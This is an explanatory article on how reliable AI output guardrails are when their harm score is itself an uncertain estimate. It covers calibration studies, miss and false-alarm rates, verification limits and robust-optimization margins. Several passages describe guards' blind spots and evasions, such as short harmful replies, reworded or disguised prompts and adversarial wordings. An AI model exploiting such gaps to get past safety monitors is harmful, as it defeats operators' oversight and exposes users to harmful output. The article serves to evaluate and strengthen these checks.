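# Safety checks on AI outputs when the harm score is itself an uncertain estimate

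## What does a safety check compare, and where does its number come from?

A guardrail is a program that sits between an AI model and whoever receives its output, and releases or blocks each output. Many guardrails use a second model to estimate how likely an output is to be harmful, and release the output if the estimate is below a limit. The estimate can be wrong, so a pass is only as reliable as the second model. Robust optimization, chance constraints and finite-sample statistics all predate language models and deal with this kind of decision, where a rule limits a quantity that can only be estimated.

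*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes a simple safety check. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, drafts a reply of at most 120 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A safety filter called Jev then estimates the probability that the draft is harmful. If the probability is below 0.5, the user gets the reply; otherwise the filter blocks it.

"Harm" has two meanings here. *True harm* is whether this reply, if given to this user, would cause damage of the kind the operator forbids. The check exists to limit true harm, but nobody can observe it when the reply is released. The *harm score* (0.04 in this case) is the number the program compares with the limit. The *limit* (0.5) is the largest harm value the rule allows. The *estimator* is the model or procedure that produces the score. An estimator that classifies prompts or replies is usually called a *guard model*.

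When a draft fails the check, the system can *abstain* by returning nothing or a fixed safe reply. *Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) bases its method for choosing safe actions on the assumption that a default action with guaranteed safety always exists. For a chatbot, that would be something like a stock refusal. This assumption is usually fair, but less so when a user asks what to do about an overdose, because withholding help could itself cause harm.

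The *miss rate* is the share of truly harmful drafts that the check releases, while the *residual risk* is the share of released drafts that are truly harmful. When harmful drafts are rare, the residual risk can be much lower than the miss rate. For example, a check can miss one in ten harmful drafts even if only one in several hundred released drafts is harmful.

Inspectors of physical goods have the same problem. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), gives the example of industrial waste water that may contain at most 10 nanograms of dissolved mercury per litre. The limit applies to the true concentration, but the inspector has only a reading. The guide therefore distinguishes a tolerance limit for true values from an acceptance limit for readings, and calls the gap between them a guard band. The equivalent for output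 checks is a *margin*, which is how far below the limit a harm score must be to allow for error. The Jev check has no margin, so a score of 0.49 passes. The guide also assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for every significant systematic effect it recognizes, which is a strong assumption to make about a guard model.

### Where the score comes from

In many guards built on language models, the score starts as a choice between two words. *ShieldGemma*, a safety classifier from Google, puts the user's text and a written policy into a template that asks whether the text violates the policy, and the answer has to begin with Yes or No. The model assigns a raw number, called a logit, to each possible next token, and the software turns the logits for those two words into a probability. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives the formula for a guard whose two words are "safe" and "unsafe":

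p = exp(u) / (exp(s) + exp(u))

Here u is the logit for "unsafe" and s is the logit for "safe". With u = 1 and s = 4, p is about 0.047, and the draft passes.

The formula yields a number between 0 and 1 whatever the logits are, so a score of 0.047 does not by itself mean that 47 of every 1,000 drafts with that score are harmful. Only labelled examples can show whether that is true. The same text can also get a different score if the operator rewords the policy, and "true harm" has no fixed meaning until somebody has written down what counts as harm.

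The 0.5 threshold is mostly a convention and does not reflect how much harm an operator is prepared to accept. *HarmAug-Guard*, a classifier with 435 million parameters, can score a reply in the context of its prompt. Its documentation gives 0.5 as the default because the original paper used it, and suggests a lower value for catching borderline content.

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built a guard that measures how well the label "unsafe" accounts for a text, does the same for "safe", and takes the difference. They turn that difference into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. Suppose the guard's likelihoods are exactly right and it returns 0.9, which means the text is nine times as likely under "unsafe" as under "safe". If only 2% of real drafts are harmful, Bayes' rule gives odds of harm of nine times 2/98, or a probability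 of about 16%. The score would have to reach 0.98 for harm to be as likely as not. Even with exact likelihoods, calculating the probability of harm requires the share of harmful drafts in real traffic, which Lek and colleagues note is often unknown.

### Three sources of error

Suppose a team measures a guard's miss rate at 10%. The figure can be wrong for several reasons. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) sorts such reasons by what it would take to remove them.

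The most familiar source of uncertainty is noise from finite data. If the 10% comes from 20 misses among 200 harmful test drafts, another 200 drafts from the same source could easily have given 14 or 26 misses. Training also adds noise, because a guard trained on a different sample would give some drafts different scores. More data reduces both kinds of noise.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove a systematic fault in the estimator. For example, *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard that scores a reply token by token, so it needs a rule for turning those scores into a verdict. A rule that requires a long run of high scores cannot flag a harmful reply of one to three tokens, however high the scores are. Such rules still do well on benchmarks because most test sets contain few harmful replies that short. Lek and colleagues found a different kind of fault in guards that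 predict a single verdict word. The phrase "credit card details" could dominate the verdict, and moving the phrase within the prompt could reverse it.

The last source is a difference between the outputs in the test and the outputs in use. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that look up documents before answering, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation. The researchers collected 6,795 harmful queries, attached five Wikipedia passages to each, and had eight language models write replies. Five guards then judged each reply twice, once with the bare query and once with the query and its passages. On average the verdict changed in 8.4% of cases, and in a hand-labelled sample of 150 changes, 64% went from right to wrong. A team that tested its guard on bare queries and then switched on document lookup would be relying on a miss rate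 measured without lookup.

In practice these sources combine. The blind spot for short replies is a systematic fault, but it does little damage until the outputs change and short harmful replies become common. The guard may not give a warning when this happens, because most methods for estimating uncertainty are calibrated only for data that resemble the training data, as Haußmann and colleagues point out.

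Statisticians also distinguish between uncertainty that comes from inherently random effects and uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, which further information can in principle reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) calls the first "aleatoric" and the second "epistemic". The boundary between them depends on what the analyst's model includes. A coin toss is the standard example of randomness, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. Similarly, when a reply explains how to pick a lock, a guard that receives only the text has to treat it as a matter of chance whether the reader is outside their own flat or somebody else's. A system with more information about the reader could reduce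 that uncertainty.

Finite-data noise in a measured miss rate reflects ignorance, because more labels reduce it, and Haußmann and colleagues warn against treating it as randomness. The other two sources of error also reflect ignorance. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* acknowledges that the distinction may not matter for one forced decision. It matters a great deal over a million decisions, because chance evens out across drafts while a wrong miss rate affects all of them together.

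### What a proof about the check covers

The comparison is easy to get right. A few lines of code can release a draft only if its score is below 0.5, and a verification tool can prove that the program never releases a draft with a score of 0.5 or more. The proof is certain but covers only the score. If the guard gives working instructions for a poison a score of 0.04, the program releases them and the proof still holds.

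A proof that a program meets its specification compares two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, which both rest on the same assumptions about the world. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) illustrates this with a false alarm from October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles. The radar signals were reflecting off the moon, which had just risen. A proof that the warning program met its specification would not have helped, because the assumptions behind both left out the moon. Smith proposed calling what such a proof establishes "relative consistency" instead of correctness.

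Current work on AI agents draws a similar boundary. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a monitor for AI agents' tool calls and proves its decision procedure correct, relative to a reviewed formal specification and trusted inputs. The guarantee does not cover harm in the text of a reply, because whether something is harmful depends on context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that formal policy languages cannot express predicates that depend on context in this way.

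Formal verification can also be used to check the estimator. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) defines harmful regions in a classifier's internal representation of text and uses proofs to check whether the classifier flags everything inside them. Every classifier it tested failed to flag parts of these regions. Such a proof covers far more than any list of test prompts could, but someone still has to define the harmful region correctly.

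*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as giving a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions". A critic in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, published by the research organization FAR.AI, argues that this only moves the problem, since someone must then show that the assumptions match the real world. That seems right for output checks, where nearly all the doubt is about the estimator rather than the comparison.

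### A running example

Take a chatbot whose drafts are truly harmful 2% of the time. Its guard has a measured miss rate of 10% and blocks 5% of harmless drafts. The operator wants a residual risk of at most 0.5%. Out of 100,000 drafts:

| | Released | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Harmless | 93,100 | 4,900 | 98,000 |
| All drafts | 93,300 | 6,700 | 100,000 |

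Harmful drafts that get through make up 0.2% of all drafts, and the check releases 93.3% of all drafts. The residual risk is 0.2 / 93.3, or about 0.21%, comfortably inside the target. In general, with h for the harmful share, m for the miss rate and b for the share of harmless drafts blocked:

residual risk = hm / (hm + (1 − h)(1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule, which Kim and colleagues also use. They count a classifier's verdicts on labelled cases, have the user supply the share of cases that are harmful, and calculate the probability of harm given each verdict.

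Now suppose the true miss rate is 30% while the measured rate stays at 10%. The check releases 93,700 drafts, 600 of them harmful, so the residual risk is about 0.64%. Setting the formula equal to the target of 0.005, with h = 0.02 and b = 0.05, gives 0.0199m = 0.004655, so m is about 0.234. The operator therefore exceeds the target once the true miss rate passes about 23%, even though the check works as written and every released draft has passed it.

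Even a small share of very short replies can raise the guard's overall miss rate a lot. Suppose the guard misses all very short harmful replies and 10% of the rest. If 15% of harmful drafts in use are very short, the overall miss rate is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.10, or 23.5%. If 22% are very short, it is roughly 30%.

Meeting the target also depends on the share of drafts that are harmful. With a miss rate of exactly 10%, the system no longer meets the target once about 4.6% of drafts are harmful, which could happen just because the chatbot attracts different users.

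In the example, nearly all the operator's uncertainty about the number of harmful drafts released comes from not knowing the miss rate. A million released drafts would include about 2,140 harmful ones at a miss rate of 10%, and about 6,400 at 30%. If drafts are independent, chance typically moves the 10% total by only about 50.

### Questions to put to a guarantee

Suppose a vendor states that its check "keeps harmful output below 0.5%". Four questions make the statement definite enough to test.

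- About which quantity? The 0.5% could be an average harm score, a miss rate or a residual risk. A check with a miss rate of 0.5% would do far better than the one in the example, whose miss rate can be 23% with the residual risk still under 0.5%.
- Over which outputs? The figure might cover all drafts, released drafts only, or the drafts in one benchmark. In the Jev experiment, prompts that scored below 0.3 went straight to the language model, and only prompts with middling scores led to a review of the reply. A figure for reviewed replies would leave out every bad answer to an innocent-looking question.
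- With what probability? "At most 0.5% of released drafts are harmful" is a claim about a rate. "We are 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.5%" allows for an unlucky test sample as well, and a guarantee can need both numbers.
- Under which assumptions? The usual ones are that the labels are right, that drafts in use resemble drafts in the test, and that the harmful share is still 2%. For each of them it is worth asking who would notice if it stopped being true.

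## How accurate are the harm scores in use?

A harm score is *calibrated* if it matches how often harm occurs. For example, nine in ten outputs scored 0.9 should be harmful. Testing this requires many labelled outputs, sorted into bins of similar scores, because a single output is either harmful or harmless. A *reliability diagram* plots each bin's average score against the share of its outputs that are harmful, and for a calibrated guard the points lie on the diagonal. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between score and share, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin.

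The table below works this out for the running example, with the same 100,000 drafts as before and invented scores.

| Harm score | Drafts | Average score | Harmful drafts | Share harmful | Gap (points) | Gap × share of all drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 90,000 | 0.02% | 120 | 0.13% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 3,300 | 25% | 80 | 2.4% | 22.6 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 2,700 | 70% | 300 | 11.1% | 58.9 | 1.59 |
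| 0.9 to 1 | 4,000 | 97% | 1,500 | 37.5% | 59.5 | 2.38 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 4.8%, and about four-fifths of it comes from drafts that the check blocks. The lowest bin holds 90% of drafts but adds almost nothing to it, even though the harm rate in that bin is nearly seven times the bin's average score.

If 400 of the harmful drafts in the top bin had scored close to zero instead, the miss rate would be 30%, well above the 0.5% target, but the ECE would rise only to 5.2%. Errors in the lowest scores matter most to a release rule because those drafts reach users. If a draft scores 0.97 but should have scored 0.6, the check blocks it either way.

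### Good ranking, poor probabilities

A guard ranks well if harmful outputs tend to score higher than harmless ones. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score leaves the ranking as good as before, but a limit of 0.5 would then block nothing. A guard can also be well calibrated without ranking well. If it gave every draft in the example a score of 0.02, it would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because harmful and harmless drafts would score the same.

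The standard correction, *temperature scaling*, divides the guard's logits by a number T, fitted on labelled examples, before turning them into a probability. With T = 3, the score of the earlier draft with logits of 1 for "unsafe" and 4 for "safe" rises from 0.047 to 0.27. This moves scores towards 0.5 but never across it, so a check with its limit at 0.5 releases the same drafts as before.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tried this on six general-purpose language models acting as moderators. Doing so cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts. An operator choosing a guard by ECE alone from the five models in Hu's main ranking would have picked OLMo-2-7B, which had an ECE of 12.7% but the highest miss rate, 54%. Its ECE was 31% on harmful items and 6% on harmless ones.

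Some guards also produce so few intermediate scores that an operator will find it hard to set a margin. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that outputs only a label with one that writes out its reasoning first. The label-only guard had an ECE of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, and when limited to 1% false alarms, it kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

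### Nine guards on twelve datasets

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, ICLR 2025) is the main study of calibration in guard models. It tested nine guards on 12 public datasets and measured ECE on each guard's confidence in the label it chose, so harm scores of 0.03 and 0.97 both count as 97% confidence. Average ECE ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% for prompts and from 11.4% to 28.0% for replies. The guards were generally overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts with at least 90% confidence.

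Calibration varied widely around these averages. The original Llama-Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another, HarmBench. Because HarmBench consists of harmful requests, an ECE that high can only come from confident verdicts of "safe", the error a release rule is meant to prevent. Calibration also depended on which chatbot wrote the replies. On one adversarial test set, the same guard's ECE was 10.5% for replies by Llama 2 and 49.4% for replies by Solar, so an operator who changes the chatbot cannot assume that the old calibration still holds.

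Liu and colleagues tried three corrections:

- Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE on replies for eight of the nine guards, but by 3.3 points at most. The researchers fitted each temperature on one dataset and used it on all the others, whereas Hu fitted and tested on two halves of the same pool. That probably explains much of the difference between the two results.
- *Contextual calibration* feeds the guard a blank input to see which way it leans, then divides that lean out. (WildGuard, for instance, gave a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe.) This helped five of the six guards that judge prompts, but raised WildGuard's average ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%. On replies it took MD-Judge, the best guard there, from 11.4% to 33.3%.
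- *Batch calibration* estimates the lean from a batch of unlabelled inputs. It made the average ECE on prompts worse for all six guards.

No correction brought any guard's average below 11%.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests a cause. They replaced replies with a blank space and asked Llama-Guard 3 to judge the reply alone. It gave the blank an average 63% probability of being safe after harmless prompts and 16% after harmful ones. The harm score for a reply therefore partly reflects how harmful the prompt is, and a harmful reply to a harmless prompt will tend to score too low.

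### Training a guard on probabilities

Guards usually learn from yes-or-no labels. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained one on probabilities instead. It reads the start of a reply while the chatbot is still writing and predicts whether the finished reply will be harmful. For each opening, the researchers had the chatbot write 16 continuations, had a judge model label each finished reply, and used the share labelled harmful as the training target. Four harmful replies, for example, gave a target of 0.25. As input, the guard gets the chatbot's 50 most likely tokens at each step, with their probabilities, rather than only the token the chatbot chose.

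After ten tokens, ProbGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.7% to 9.9% across nine combinations of chatbot and dataset. It averaged 3.7%, compared with 13.1% for the best competing method. This gap is large, but the comparison uses the kind of target ProbGuard predicts, while most of the competitors learned to predict something else.

The judge's errors also carry over into the targets. On one test set, the judge missed 5.6% of harmful replies and flagged 5.8% of harmless ones. On such data, an opening that never led to harm would get an average target of about 5.8%, so even a guard that reproduced its targets perfectly could not identify openings with a true risk of 0.5%. Sampling also adds noise. Compared with using 128 continuations, using 16 gave a typical error of 7 points and changed the verdict for 3.6% of openings. Sampling continuations helps to decide when to stop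 a reply early, but a finished draft has no continuations to sample, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the draft is harmful.

*Do Your Guardrails Even Guard?* (Das Antar, Huan and Banovic, AIES 2025) estimates a whole distribution for a probability. Its "guardrails" are instructions in a prompt, such as telling a model that rates CVs to ignore the applicant's name. The *activation probability* is how often the system should switch an instruction on, not the chance that a filter blocks something. The method starts from a distribution centred on 0.5 and updates it according to how closely the model's ratings match those of experts. For an instruction based on evidence about good CVs, the average was 0.64, with a 94% range from about 0.25 to 1. For a deliberately wrong instruction, the average was 0.36, with a range from about 0 to 0.76, so the two ranges overlap heavily.

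An operator could describe a miss rate in the same way, as a spread of plausible values, but would need a different updating rule. Das Antar and colleagues weight each value by the inverse of a distance between two sets of ratings, and adding records does not concentrate that weight on fewer values. With a standard likelihood, the spread would narrow as records were added, so it would show how precisely the test data determined the miss rate.

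### Misses and false alarms together

Most guard papers report verdicts instead of probabilities. The two rates that matter are the miss rate and the *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless outputs that the guard blocks. Either rate is easy to keep low if the other is ignored. Lek and colleagues tested guards on harmless prompts containing phrases typical of attacks and found no false alarms from ShieldGemma. But in Hu's tests, ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

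The next table applies published pairs of rates to the running example, where 2% of drafts are harmful. LR-Guard's figures come from *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), and PolyGuard-8B's come from *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guards. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a whole system's refusals of biology prompts, including refusals that come from the chatbot's own training. The other figures are Hu's.

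| System | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Residual risk in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR-Guard | 4.5% | 4.0% | 0.10% |
| PolyGuard-8B (prompts) | 9.6% | 9.1% | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 19.4% | 9.7% | 0.44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (biology) | 34% | 1% | 0.70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7% | 84.8% | 1.02% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54.1% | 9.8% | 1.21% |
| No check | 100% | 0% | 2.00% |

Llama-3.1-8B catches more harmful drafts than PolyGuard-8B, but its residual risk (the share of harmful drafts among those it lets through) is nearly five times as high because it also blocks so many harmless drafts. The miss rate doesn't reflect this because it is calculated only from harmful drafts.

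These rates come from particular test sets, and some guards do much worse on other prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares accuracy on 1,300 public benchmark prompts with accuracy on 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best accuracy overall, but it fell from 91% on the public prompts to 34% on the new ones. Chance typically accounts for about four points in a sample of 145, far too little to explain the drop. The paper suggests that the guard had overfitted to public benchmarks or had seen some of the prompts in training. The 34% cannot go into the table because accuracy combines misses and false alarms, but an operator who relied on the 91% would badly underestimate at least one of those error rates on prompts like the new ones.

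*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that guards' scores also shift when somebody rewords a reply without changing its meaning, and that smaller guards are less consistent. In *TRACE*, PolyGuard-8B's F1 score on replies, which combines misses and false alarms, fell to 30% when the prompts were disguised.

### What laboratories report about deployed checks

Laboratories publish less about their own checks than academics do about open guards, and they rarely give both miss and false-alarm rates for the same data. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a fast topic classifier that passes suspect conversations to a slower reasoning model, which can block the reply. On a deliberately difficult test set, the whole system missed 5.2% of high-risk biology cases and 19.4% of cybersecurity cases. The results table gives no false-alarm rate. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 34% of high-risk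 biology prompts. This does not contradict OpenAI's results, because SecureBio used different prompts and tested before release, but it shows how much a miss rate depends on who assembles the test.

Reflection AI comes closer to reporting both. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google's work on adding probes to its deployed models.) With the limit set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe missed 6.9% of harmful passages, against 27.3% for a separate language model reading the text. The miss rate is measured per passage, but the 5% limit is per conversation. A language model also labelled the passages, leaving one unlabelled if different lines of questioning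 led to different answers. The 6.9% therefore excludes many of the borderline cases where a guard would struggle most.

Alfano and colleagues use "calibration" in a different sense, to mean choosing this limit so that the guard flags harmless text at a set rate. The scores need not match any frequency of harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on Anthropic's classifiers, uses the word in the same way for a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of user conversations. A check that blocked only 0.1% of the drafts in the running example would miss at least 95% of the harmful ones. Such a low rate makes sense only for harms that ordinary users almost never ask about.

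The rate at which a check fires also doesn't measure how often it is wrong. At the launch of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. When they trigger, a less capable model answers instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that one outside tester saw this switch on about 8% of benchmark tasks, while another saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures differ mainly because they come from different sets of questions.

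*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch because missing a harmful one could be catastrophic. A retrained classifier later cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic checked that it would "still generally trigger" for harmful content but gave no miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether safety declined. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity and reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but again gave no rates.

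### Which figures can support a 0.5% target?

In the example, 2% of drafts are harmful before any check, so a guard that misses more than roughly a quarter of them cannot meet the 0.5% target, even with no false alarms. Llama Guard 3, which missed 34.5% of harmful items in Hu's tests, would not meet the target on those items. A guard with a true miss rate of 10% would, and a few hundred labelled examples are enough to distinguish the two rates. A rough estimate of the miss rate can therefore be enough to support a residual risk below 1%, provided that the drafts in use resemble those in the test. The operator also needs to know what share of drafts are harmful, which none of these guard tests measures.

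These calibration errors are too large for an operator who wants to treat the harm score as a probability and release only drafts that score below 0.005. That threshold is half a percentage point, so scores at the bottom of the scale would have to be accurate to a fraction of a point. The guards in the ICLR study had average errors of 11 to 28 points, and ProbGuard's error of 3.7 points is still about seven times the threshold.

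This evidence also doesn't support claiming a *miss rate* below 1%. The lowest in the table is LR-Guard's 4.5%, or nine misses among the benchmark's 200 unsafe prompts, and one more miss would add half a percentage point. A firm upper bound below 1% would require far more labelled examples.

More examples help only if the labels are right. *GLiGuard* (2026) found that a substantial portion of its guard's apparent misses came from debatable labels. When Hu had two AI models relabel 150 benchmark items, each disagreed with about 6% of the original labels. Suppose a team checks released drafts by hand and wrongly marks 1% of the harmless ones as harmful. If the true residual risk is 0.21%, the team will measure about 1.2% and conclude that the check missed its target when it actually met it.

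## How large a margin does protection against the worst case need?

If a guard's scores can be off by several points, an operator can choose to release only the drafts that would pass even with the largest possible error. Robust optimization generalizes this precaution by requiring a limit that depends on an uncertain number to hold for every value the number might have. The analyst chooses this set of values, called the *uncertainty set*, in advance.

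In the simplest case there is one score. Write s for the harm score, t for the true probability of harm and L for the limit, and suppose the score is never wrong by more than D. Then t could be anything from s − D to s + D. The operator wants t to be below L throughout that range, and it is enough to check the top of it: s + D must be below L. In other words:

s < L − D

The margin is therefore D, the largest error the harm score can have. With a limit of 0.5 and errors of up to 0.1, the check releases only drafts that score below 0.4. If D is as large as the limit L, no draft passes. A limit of 0.005 would therefore block every draft even with ProbGuard, because its average error is 3.7 percentage points (0.037) and its largest error must be at least that.

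Nemirovski (2012), in *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization*, traces robust optimization to work by Soyster in 1973, which other researchers ignored for more than two decades. According to Delage, in *A short introduction to robust optimization*, people long thought it too conservative. Its basic form, as described by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) in *Robust Optimization*, assumes that the decision maker has to choose before learning the true values and cannot tolerate any violation while those values lie in the uncertainty set. The decision maker is responsible only for values in that set, so the guarantee for an output check does not cover a draft whose score is wrong by more than D.

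### What small errors did to 90 linear programs

The best-known evidence that small errors matter comes from *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000), which uses 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a standard library of test problems. A linear program is a problem of choosing quantities, such as how much of each product to make, to minimize a cost while keeping various weighted sums within limits.

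The researchers solved each problem as published, then sorted its coefficients into exact and uncertain ones. They treated coefficients in equations as exact, along with simple fractions with denominators up to 100. A coefficient such as 8.598819 looked like a measurement, so they treated it as uncertain. They then changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01% and checked whether the original solution still met the constraints.

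In 13 of the 90 problems, it broke at least one constraint by more than 50% of the required value. In the problem PILOT4, the violation reached 210,000%. The study's table, which Delage reproduces, lists 27 problems in which errors of 1% or less gave at least one constraint a more than 2% chance of being violated by more than 5%.

One constraint in PILOT4, for example, requires a sum to be at least 23.4. In the published solution, the uncertain terms add up to about −104,935 and the one exact term is about 104,958, so the sum is 23.4, with no margin. If every uncertain coefficient is wrong by 0.1% in the direction that lowers the sum, the sum falls by 105, about four and a half times the required value. When Ben-Tal and colleagues drew 1,000 samples of random errors of up to 0.1%, the errors broke the constraint half the time, and the average violation was 125%.

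The PILOT4 solution fails because it sits exactly on the limit and because a small result is the difference between two huge terms. An output check with no margin has the first problem, since it releases a draft that scores 0.49, but not the second, because an error of 0.01 in a single score moves that score by only 0.01. PILOT4 is a good reason to have a margin, but it doesn't show how badly a check without one would do.

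In these problems, allowing for errors of 0.1% also always worsened the objective by less than 1%. That result depends on data accurate to three digits, far more accurate than any guard in the previous section. The loss grows with the error. Delage gives the example of a drug company whose most profitable plan loses 22% of its profit if one raw material yields 2% less of the active ingredient than expected. A robust plan gives up 6% of the profit in advance and uses a different raw material, whose yield is uncertain by only 0.5%.

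### Boxes, ellipsoids and budgets

With a single score, the operator only has to choose how large to make D. When a check adds several scores, the operator also has to choose which combinations of errors to guard against.

Suppose a guard scores each draft for 25 separate hazards, and each score may be wrong by up to 0.02. The operator adds the scores because the chance that at least one hazard is present can't be more than the sum of their probabilities. The operator wants the true total to stay below 0.6.

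- A *box* lets every error take any value up to 0.02, whatever the others do. In the worst case all 25 scores are too low by 0.02, so the margin is 25 × 0.02 = 0.50.
- An *ellipsoid* rules out combinations in which all the errors are extreme at once. Divide each error by 0.02, square the results and add them up. The set contains the combinations for which this sum is at most Ω², where Ω is a safety parameter that the operator chooses. The largest possible total error is Ω × 0.02 × √25, which is 0.30 for Ω = 3.
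- A *budgeted* set, which Bertsimas and Sim proposed in *The Price of Robustness* (2004), limits how many scores can be wrong by the full amount. With a budget of 15 out of 25, the margin is 15 × 0.02 = 0.30.

| Uncertainty set | Worst case inside the set | Margin | Total score must be below | Chance that the true total breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | All 25 errors at 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.10 | None |
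| Ellipsoid, Ω = 3 | All 25 errors at 0.012 | 0.30 | 0.30 | At most 1.1% |
| Budget of 15 | 15 errors at 0.02, the rest zero | 0.30 | 0.30 | At most 1.1% |
| Budget of 10 | 10 errors at 0.02, the rest zero | 0.20 | 0.40 | At most 13.5% |

The probabilities in the last column assume that the errors are independent and symmetric, meaning that a score is as likely to be too high as too low by any given amount. The bound for the ellipsoid is then exp(−Ω²/2), which is about 1.1% when Ω = 3. For a budget of Γ out of n scores, the bound is exp(−Γ²/(2n)), which is also about 1.1% for 15 out of 25. These bounds are cautious. If a coin toss decided whether each score was 0.02 too high or 0.02 too low, the total error would exceed 0.30 in only about one in 2,200 drafts.

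The box margin grows in proportion to the number of scores, while the ellipsoid margin grows with the square root of that number. With Ω = 3, the ellipsoid margin is smaller only if there are more than nine scores. For a single score, the ellipsoid margin would be 0.06, although 0.02 is enough to cover every possible error. Most of the guards described so far compare one score with one limit, so an ellipsoid would not reduce their margin.

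*Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) compares the box and ellipsoid sets on an antenna made of 40 rings, designed to send as little signal as possible in unwanted directions. With no errors in the ring settings, the ordinary design had a stray signal of 0.018, but errors of 0.1% raised it to between 97 and 536. The stray signal was about 0.11 for the box design and 0.065 for the ellipsoid design, and both stayed near those levels even with errors of 2%. At that error level, the ellipsoid design broke another constraint by up to 0.009, while the box design broke none.

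### When one guard produces all the scores

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski warn that an ellipsoid is appropriate only when there are strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and large ones are rare. Errors in an antenna's ring settings may well be independent, but errors in twenty-five scores from one guard probably aren't, because the same model reads the same text each time and a misreading is likely to affect many scores at once.

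Suppose the guard underrates every hazard by 0.02 when a draft contains a lot of slang. The total for those drafts is then 0.50 too low, so a margin of 0.30 is not enough. If 5% of drafts contain that much slang, the limit could fail on 5% of drafts instead of 1.1%.

A much weaker correlation between the errors removes almost all of the ellipsoid's advantage. If every pair of the 25 errors has a correlation of 0.07, the typical size of the total error grows by a factor of √(1 + 24 × 0.07), or about 1.6. The margin for Ω = 3 then rises from 0.30 to 0.49, almost the same as for the box.

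The assumption that errors are symmetric is also doubtful. People who want a harmful answer will look for wordings that the guard scores too low, so the drafts they get through will nearly all have errors in the same direction. A box protects against both problems because it assumes nothing about how the errors combine, but it still assumes that no single error exceeds 0.02.

An operator who knew how the errors were distributed could calculate a margin from the distribution, which is how chance constraints work.

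### Proofs over a region of a guard's representations

In the examples so far, the text is fixed and its true harm is uncertain. The proofs in *Beyond Red-Teaming* use the same mathematics, but there the text varies. The uncertainty set is the harmful region, and the guard's score has to be above the blocking threshold everywhere in it.

A guard of this type converts a text into a long list of numbers called the last *hidden state*. A final step, the classification head, multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers ran known harmful prompts through the guard and drew a box around their hidden states. They rotated the box to fit the data closely, which doesn't affect the scores.

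A higher sum always gives a higher score, so the lowest score in the box occurs where the sum is lowest. This is the point where each number with a positive weight has its smallest value in the box and each number with a negative weight has its largest. If the score there is above the threshold, so is every other score in the box.

For example, suppose a guard uses two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of zero. In the box, the first number runs from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 4. The lowest sum is 2 × 1 − 4 = −2, which gives a score of 0.12. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the proof fails. If the second number went no higher than 1, the lowest sum would be 1 and the score 0.73, and the proof would succeed. In the first case, the failure comes from one corner of the box, and there may be no harmful prompt near that corner.

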